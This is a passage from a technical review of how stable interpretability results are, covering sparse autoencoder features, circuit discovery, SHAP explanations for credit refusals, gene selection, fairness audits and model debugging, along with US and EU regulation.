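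Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of such ambiguity in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted well for the unstable features of other runs, even though the individual features did not match. They reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 recurred in nearly every run.

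The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the word "subspace" may suggest, because the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. A space that large would capture much of almost any set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that ambiguity may not explain every unstable feature.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared attribution graphs, which show how features in one layer influence those in another, between autoencoders trained with different seeds. Matching features one to one gave a graph reconstruction score of 0.22. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other autoencoder raised the score to 0.57. Much of the structure was therefore present in both autoencoders, but only a fifth of the decoder directions had a good single counterpart.

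Some features do not describe anything the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, yet many still received descriptions that predicted their activity well. Checking whether features recur can therefore reveal such features even when their descriptions predict well.

### The case for more consistent features

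Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should not accept seed dependence as inevitable. They pair the features of two autoencoders and average the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. On this measure, TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80.

This result is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it is an average similarity and theirs is the share of features above a similarity threshold. If 42% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.50, the average would be 0.69. Song and colleagues also used a smaller autoencoder on a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features. Their result shows how consistent features can be after careful tuning, so an analyst should not expect the same consistency from an arbitrary autoencoder.

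Features that were active more often were more consistent, with average similarity rising from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs of features with high similarity also received similar descriptions, so the measure captures more than geometry.

They support their position with a theorem about when the features are unique. Two conditions matter most: every activity must be an exact combination of at most $k$ features, and no two different combinations of $k$ features may give the same activity. If the data also cover enough combinations, any two autoencoders that reconstruct them perfectly must have the same features, apart from their order and scale. For a list of $p$ features, the theorem's set of examples has size

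$$k\binom{p}{k}^2.$$

With 16 features and $k = 3$, this number is already 940,800. With thousands of features, it is far larger than any dataset. Real autoencoders also do not reconstruct their inputs perfectly. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle but does not guarantee it for a language model.

Nobody knows how many true features a language model has. Song and colleagues used simulations, where the number is known, to test autoencoders with too many or too few learned features. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, the learned features had a similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 between runs, because several learned features could represent the same true one. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, these similarities fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

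One study found TopK autoencoders more consistent than ReLU ones, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One likely reason is that the study's ReLU autoencoder had many rarely active features, which lowered its average consistency. Anyone claiming that one design is more stable therefore needs to state the measure and the sparsity.

Researchers can also combine several autoencoders into a more stable one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting autoencoder. It reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had fewer unstable features. Like ensembling, this method requires training many autoencoders instead of one.

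### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, or of the connections (edges) between them, that is thought to carry out a task. One standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another is to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. A third, called Greater-Than, is to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

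To score an edge $e$, researchers run the model on a prompt $x$ but replace the signal on that edge with the signal from an altered prompt $x'$, for example one with a different name. The score is the resulting change in the output $Y$:

$$S(e)=Y\bigl(x,M_e(x')\bigr)-Y\bigl(x,M_e(x)\bigr),$$

where $M_e$ is the signal on the edge. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so most studies estimate the scores from gradients instead of testing every edge. One common method, EAP-IG, averages gradients along a path between the two prompts, much as integrated gradients does.

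### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They drew 100 bootstrap samples for each task and used each sample to search for a circuit. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, and it corresponds to the prediction. The overlap is the average Jaccard similarity between the edges of pairs of circuits.

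| Task and model | Circuit error (standard deviation) | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.21 (0.02) | 0.42 |
| Greater-Than, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.21 (0.02) | 0.33 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.11 (0.03) | 0.67 |
| Names, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 (0.05) | 0.39 |
| Names, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 0.08 (0.02) | 1.00 |
| Verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 (0.03) | 0.66 |
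| Verb agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.75 (0.03) | 0.69 |

Greater-Than on the Llama models is the clearest case of a steady score with changing edges. In nearly every sample, the circuits matched the model's answer on about 79% of prompts, but two circuits for the Instruct model typically shared only a third of their combined edges. For names and verb agreement, the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on most prompts. Their errors were also steady, but circuits that fail this often are poor explanations even if they recur. On GPT-2 small, every sample gave the same verb-agreement circuit, with a low error.

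These changes arise partly because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. On GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact scores was often about half their average, and with gradient estimates it often exceeded the average. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but an edge just above the cutoff in one sample can still drop out of the circuit in the next because its estimated effect is slightly smaller.

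Surprisingly, circuits changed less when the prompts were replaced with new ones from the same generator, or with paraphrases, than when the original prompts were bootstrapped. The average overlap was 0.43 for bootstrap samples, 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases, across the five combinations of task and model that had all three tests. For the names task on Llama 3.2 1B, the circuit error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples but only 0.15 with new prompts, so the original prompts probably differed in size or content from the new ones. The bootstrap figures may therefore exaggerate how much these circuits would change in another study.

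### Changing the search settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and varied the search method. For the Greater-Than task on the Instruct model, six of seven settings gave an error of 0.19 or 0.20, so an analyst could not have used the error to choose among the resulting circuits. Yet the circuits had between 10 and 28 edges, and the smallest shared just three edges with the largest.

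The circuits were partly consistent. Together, 330 circuits found for the same task in GPT-2 small, under many combinations of settings, used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. About half of these edges appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, while a handful appeared in more than 80%. Reporting how often each edge appears would distinguish that handful from the rest, which a single circuit diagram cannot do.

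They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight circuits in the table would pass.

### Where circuits are more stable

*CircuitKIT* (2026) did find circuits that recur, with overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 in a search of six families of models with three seeds. These circuits consisted of whole components rather than edges, which makes high overlap easier to get. GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and feedforward layers, and two random selections of half of them would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33. The *CircuitKIT* circuits beat random ones of the same size at their tasks. But the same components can recur reliably without being enough to do the task. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, scores ranged from 1.00 down to 0.24, with the lowest for names on Gemma 2 2B.

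*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found high overlap for edges as well, in circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. Three searches with different seeds and prompts gave equally accurate circuits, with overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0.

Some of the instability reported elsewhere may come from mixing different kinds of prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that differently worded templates for the same task activate different circuits. A sample with more prompts from one template could therefore favour that template's edges. The estimation method matters too, because even with the templates separated, the paper's alternative to EAP-IG gave more repeatable circuits with a similar error.

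A circuit's combined effect can also be more stable than its edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B to reduce toxic or sycophantic answers. When the researchers redrew the example prompts, the edge overlap was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. But the method averages the directions of all the features in a circuit, and these averages had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The reduction in unwanted answers was also nearly the same each time. Two redraws are limited evidence, but the result fits the earlier one for correlated inputs, where a group's importance was stable although that of its members was not.

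## Deciding what an importance can be used for

An analyst who finds that a network's feature importances change with the seed or the sample still has to decide whether to use them. A lender explaining one refusal needs an accurate account of one network, but a laboratory choosing which proteins to study needs a result that would hold for other patients and other networks.

### The argument from instability to distrust

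The case against relying on unstable importances has four steps.

1. Networks that predict about equally well give different feature importances.
2. The data do not show which of these networks is right.
3. Therefore, one network's importances are not a finding about the world.
4. Therefore, nobody should rely on one network's importances.

Whether equally good networks give different importances depends on the dataset. The importances differed on Black and colleagues' seizure recordings, but much less on their income data. The argument does not apply to datasets where the importances agree.

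Whether an analyst can choose between the networks depends on the data available. In the thermometer regression, the predictions of the model with weights 1 and 0 and the model with weights 0 and 1 typically differ by only 0.14, much less than the noise, but at the input $(1,-1)$ the models predict 1 and −1. A measurement's power to separate two models grows with the square of the difference between their predictions, so one measurement at that input separates them about as well as 200 ordinary ones. An experiment that heats one thermometer and cools the other would therefore distinguish the models with far fewer readings than continuing to measure the same room.

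If the first two premises hold, a single network's list of feature importances is not a finding about the world. But a result that many networks share, such as the importance of the two thermometers as a group, may still be one.

The last step does not follow, because people may also want importances to explain a particular network's decisions, not just to learn about the world. Suppose a bank trains two equally accurate networks, one using only income and the other only debt, and uses the first to decide loan applications. Income is then the reason for every refusal. The second network shows that the bank could have used a different rule, but the explanation of the rule it did use is still correct.

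### Why stability is not enough

Stable importances can be wrong for reasons that retraining will not reveal. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described pneumonia records in which patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Any accurate model trained on those records would tend to learn the pattern, and asthma would keep its importance from one seed to the next. A hospital that used such a model to decide which patients to send home would endanger those with asthma.

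In that example, the importance correctly describes the model and the records, but not the effect of asthma on an untreated patient. Other stable importances describe even the model incorrectly, which often happened with SHAP scores that used cluster centres as the background.

Gan and colleagues define reliability as agreement with the true interpretation, and they treat stability as a prerequisite for it. This is reasonable for claims about the data. For a claim about one deployed network, the explanation must be stable when the analyst recomputes it, but it may change if the network is retrained.

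### Explaining a credit refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out lenders' duties under the Act. *Comment for 1002.9* is the official commentary on refusal notices from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for the regulation. A lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. It must include every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant. The commentary doesn't fix the number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

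A notice that cites income as the main factor in a decision is accurate if income was the main factor in the network that scored the applicant. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose retrained models rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first the other half, and they call a report that cites income a coin flip. Chance may well have determined which network the lender used, but that doesn't make the notice inaccurate.

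Randomness in the explanation method is a more direct problem. For the German Credit applicant whose top-three lists differed entirely, one SHAP run by Hwang and colleagues gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while another run on the same network gave savings, checking account status and credit history. At most one of these lists can match the three factors with the largest exact SHAP values, so a lender that relies on a single run when it sends out reasons risks omitting a principal one. The lender can reduce this risk by using more background records and checking that repeated runs give the same reasons.

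Even without any randomness, a lender using a scoring system has some choice in how it selects the reasons it reports. The commentary describes two methods. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

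| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 34 | 10 | 14 |
| Debt | 30 | 36 | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| Credit history | 25 | 34 | 36 | 9 | 11 |

A notice with two reasons would name income and credit history under one method and debt and income under the other, and the regulation allows either. For a score that adds up points, each shortfall equals the size of the factor's SHAP value, computed with random filling and the comparison group as the background. The regulation therefore already allows the stated reasons to depend on the choice of baseline, as SHAP values do.

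The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to either of these. That similarity is hard to check for a network, because its factors have no points of their own. A lender can at least test whether the factors it listed as reasons affected the score. It can move them to the levels typical of applicants who barely passed, recompute the score, and compare the change with the effect of moving other factors. If moving the listed factors changes the score no more than moving the others, they were probably not the principal reasons.

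The CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices in May 2025, including one on decisions based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give accurate reasons remains in force because it comes from the regulation itself.

An applicant may also read the reasons as advice, and then retraining does matter. Someone told that debt was the reason may spend a year paying it off, only to apply to a new network that relies on income. Before giving such advice, the lender should make the proposed change in a copy of the applicant's record and see whether several retrained networks would approve the loan. It should also check whether those networks would have refused the original application. If their decisions on the original differ, the refusal was partly a matter of chance, even if the explanation for it was accurate.

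### Choosing the explanation one likes

Kumar and colleagues warn of moral hazard, because a developer who knows that equally accurate networks have different explanations can pick the one most likely to satisfy the bank's internal reviewers and ignore those that raise questions. The reviewers would see one plausible list and could not know about the others. Kumar and colleagues cite experiments by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people viewed a model for bail decisions more favourably when its explanation relied less on race and gender. People shown several different explanations of the same predictions largely distrusted the model, which gives a developer an incentive to show only one.

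The paper does not represent the Bank of England's views, and it does not document a bank doing this. The danger also depends on what the developer chooses. Choosing a network that actually ignores an applicant's sex over an equally accurate one that uses it changes how the bank treats people, and may be an improvement. Rerunning SHAP until sex drops off the list changes the reported importances but not how the bank treats people.

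Reviewers can guard against this by asking how many networks were trained, what rule was used to choose among them, and what importances the rejected networks gave. Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers test the stability of both predictions and explanations before deployment, which would give reviewers much of this information.

### What Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that include the system's expected accuracy and robustness, foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and, where applicable, information that helps to explain and interpret the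 output.

Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable rankings are a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that providers must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). That point covers circumstances that affect accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the paper mentions fall under point (iii). Their reading is plausible if a bank relies on the rankings to make or justify decisions, but Article 13 does not mention feature rankings or require them to stay the same after retraining. A provider that includes SHAP lists in its product would have good reason to state how much they vary, since a bank cannot interpret them properly otherwise.

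The information in Article 13 is for the bank, not the applicant. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Here too, the explanation concerns a decision someone has made.

The Article 13 duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

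### Choosing genes or proteins for laboratory follow-up

Importances that vary between models lose much of their value when they inform a decision to invest in testing a possible drug target, an example given by Paillard and colleagues. For such a decision, the importances should remain stable across new seeds, new samples and reasonable changes to the settings. The gene HMGCS2 in Bensmail's work would fail on the last requirement alone, because it was in most top-50 lists under one penalty and in none under another.

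The laboratory also needs an importance measure that fits its purpose. Paillard and colleagues distinguish measures that find the smallest set of variables needed for the best prediction, such as LOCO, from SAGE, which finds every variable linked to the outcome. The difference is greatest for near-duplicates, such as two genes whose activity has a correlation of 0.99. The table gives the importances of two such genes in the best possible predictor, measured as the rise in squared error, for two versions of the truth. SAGE here fills in hidden features with values that fit the known ones.

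| True weights | LOCO, gene 1 | LOCO, gene 2 | SAGE, gene 1 | SAGE, gene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

LOCO importance is tiny for both genes because either can replace the other after retraining, but removing both would raise the error by about 1. A researcher who kept only genes with a large LOCO importance would make the same mistake every time by discarding both. Selecting genes by SAGE would keep both, but in the second row, gene 2 gets nearly half of the credit despite having no effect of its own.

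For a diagnostic blood test, it may not matter which of the two genes the laboratory measures, as long as they stay correlated in future patients. The choice matters a great deal for a drug target, but importances computed from these data can't reliably show which gene to target. The analysis should therefore report both genes, and the laboratory can then test their effects separately by switching off one at a time. This experiment is like a measurement at $(1,-1)$, where the competing models make very different predictions.

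An unstable list of important genes can still be useful for choosing experiments. If testing a gene costs £5,000 and a confirmed target is worth £200,000, a test is worth running whenever the chance of success is above 2.5%. A list in which one gene in ten is a real target would therefore be profitable to test, even though it would be too unreliable to publish as a finding. The laboratory can estimate a gene's chance of success from earlier follow-up experiments, which is not the same as the share of retrained networks that select the gene.

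Resampling one dataset also can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole dataset. If a hospital processed all the tumour samples in one week and all the healthy samples in another, many genes might differ between the groups because of the processing. Networks trained on any half of the data would give these genes high importance. Only samples from another source, processed differently, would reveal the error, so a second group of patients is more useful than another hundred random splits.

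### Checking for reliance on a protected trait

A feature importance can help an auditor determine whether a lending model uses a protected trait, such as sex, but it is a poor way to tell whether the model's decisions put one group at a disadvantage.

Suppose another feature matches sex for 95% of men and 95% of women. One model approves all men and refuses all women. A second model ignores sex and uses only the matching feature, so it approves 95% of men and 5% of women. With random filling, SHAP assigns all the importance to sex in the first model and none in the second. An auditor who looked only at the importance of sex would clear the second model, even though its gap in approval rates is 90 percentage points, compared with 100 in the first.

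An auditor can test whether a model uses sex directly by changing only that entry in each record and counting how many decisions change. This test needs no attribution, and its result is exact for the records tested. To find out whether outcomes differ between groups, the auditor can compare the groups' approval and error rates. If there is a gap, importances can suggest which features, or groups of related features, to examine.

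Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, because the result depends on the training seed. That dependence is a good reason not to reuse one network's audit for its replacement. An audit of the network in use can still be accurate for that network if the auditor has dealt with SHAP's sampling noise.

Auditing a single model also can't establish whether accurate predictions from the data require a protected trait. Kumar and colleagues describe Dong and Rudin's analysis of data on criminal reoffending. Among the models that predicted well, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. A developer who finds that a model depends on race should therefore look for an equally accurate one that doesn't, and then check its outcomes too.

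In the US, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes liability under that act for disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. Treating applicants differently because of a protected trait remains illegal. Disparate impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws.

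The change took effect on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the agency's interpretation. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit. A lender that stopped comparing outcomes between groups would still risk liability under the other laws, and under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if the challenges succeed.

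### Debugging a model

Kumar and colleagues worry that a model with variable explanations will be hard to debug, because developers cannot be sure that a correction will have the intended effect. How serious this problem is depends on whether the correction involves retraining.

As long as the network stays fixed, an attribution is useful if it helps a developer choose what to test. If an attribution map highlights the ink around a skin lesion, the developer can erase the ink from the image and run the network again, which takes a few minutes. If the diagnosis changes, the network was responding to the ink in that image, however unstable the map was. Erasing the ink can create an unnatural image, so it helps to compare the result with that of erasing a similar patch elsewhere.

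When the developer retrains, the variation between networks can make a useless correction look effective. Suppose the fault appears in 40% of networks trained with the original recipe. After a correction that does nothing, a single retrained network still has a 60% chance of being free of it. The chance that five are all free of it is $0.6^5$, or 8%, and for ten it is 0.6%. The developer should train several networks with the old recipe and several with the new one, and compare how often the fault appears. This also shows whether the correction has introduced a different fault.

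### Interpretable models and stability checks

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models used for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead, such as short lists of rules or scores that add up a few points. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also rejected the idea that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. One of her examples was a three-rule model that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts.

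Rudin's argument about imperfect explanations is strongest against methods that replace a network with a simpler imitation. It is weaker against SHAP values, which summarize how the network's output changes and so can be exact even though they leave a lot out. Her argument from the Rashomon effect is harder to dismiss. If very many models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. The network may then be unnecessary, and its importances may be unstable because so many models fit.

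An interpretable model has a clear advantage for a refusal notice or an audit, because anyone can read the reasons from it without sampling or a background dataset. It can also expose a stable error. In the pneumonia study, doctors could see the asthma pattern in the interpretable model and recognise it as dangerous.

An interpretable model helps less with claims about the world. Breiman's three regression equations are all easy to read, but each implies that different variables matter. Gan and colleagues, who found that simple models were not always steadier, warn that interpretability alone does not justify trust. This is compatible with Rudin's position, since a model's rules can be perfectly clear even when it is one of many good models. Her later work with Donnelly and others addresses the problem of having many good models by examining importances across all of them.

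Bin Yu argued in 2013 that a scientific result should, at a minimum, be stable under reasonable changes to the data and the model. In 2020, she and Karl Kumbier combined this principle with two others, predictability and computability. Under their approach, the analyst first checks that a model predicts well enough to be worth interpreting, then repeats the work with different samples, models and choices such as how to clean the data. The analyst reports only the conclusions that persist.

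Yu's requirement suits the laboratory better than Rudin's, because the laboratory wants a conclusion that does not depend on a single model. But Yu's requirement leaves the analyst to judge which changes are reasonable, and an analyst who tries only small changes will find almost any result stable. For a refusal notice, the appropriate change is to rerun the explanation with a new seed while keeping the trained model fixed.

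Kumar and colleagues take a position closer to Rudin's and suggest simpler models where consistency and explainability are essential. A bank with tabular data can test this by fitting an interpretable model alongside the network and comparing their accuracy. If the two are about equally accurate, the network's extra complexity benefits the bank little and makes every explanation harder to check. If the network is clearly more accurate, the bank has to weigh that gain against the effort of running the tests below.

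| Use | Quantity needed | Test to run | Result that should stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a credit refusal | This applicant's attributions in the network that made the decision | Repeat the explanation with new seeds; move the listed factors to passing levels | The main reasons change between runs, or moving them affects the score no more than moving other factors |
| Advising an applicant what to change | Effect of a realistic change on future decisions | Apply the change to the applicant's record in several retrained networks | Many of the networks still refuse |
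| Choosing genes or proteins to study | Importance of each gene or correlated group across networks and samples | Retrain with new seeds, settings and subsets; repeat with patients from another source | Selection is no more repeatable than chance, or the result disappears in the other patients |
| Checking whether a model uses a protected trait | Effect of that trait on this network's decisions | Change only the trait in each record; test related features as a group | Decisions change although the importance list ranks the trait as negligible |
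| Checking whether outcomes differ between groups | Approval and error rates, not importances | Compare the rates between groups | The only evidence of equal treatment is a low importance |
| Debugging a model | Effect of the suspected feature on the error | Edit the feature and rerun; after a correction, retrain with several seeds | The error remains after the edit, or the fault is as common after the correction as before |
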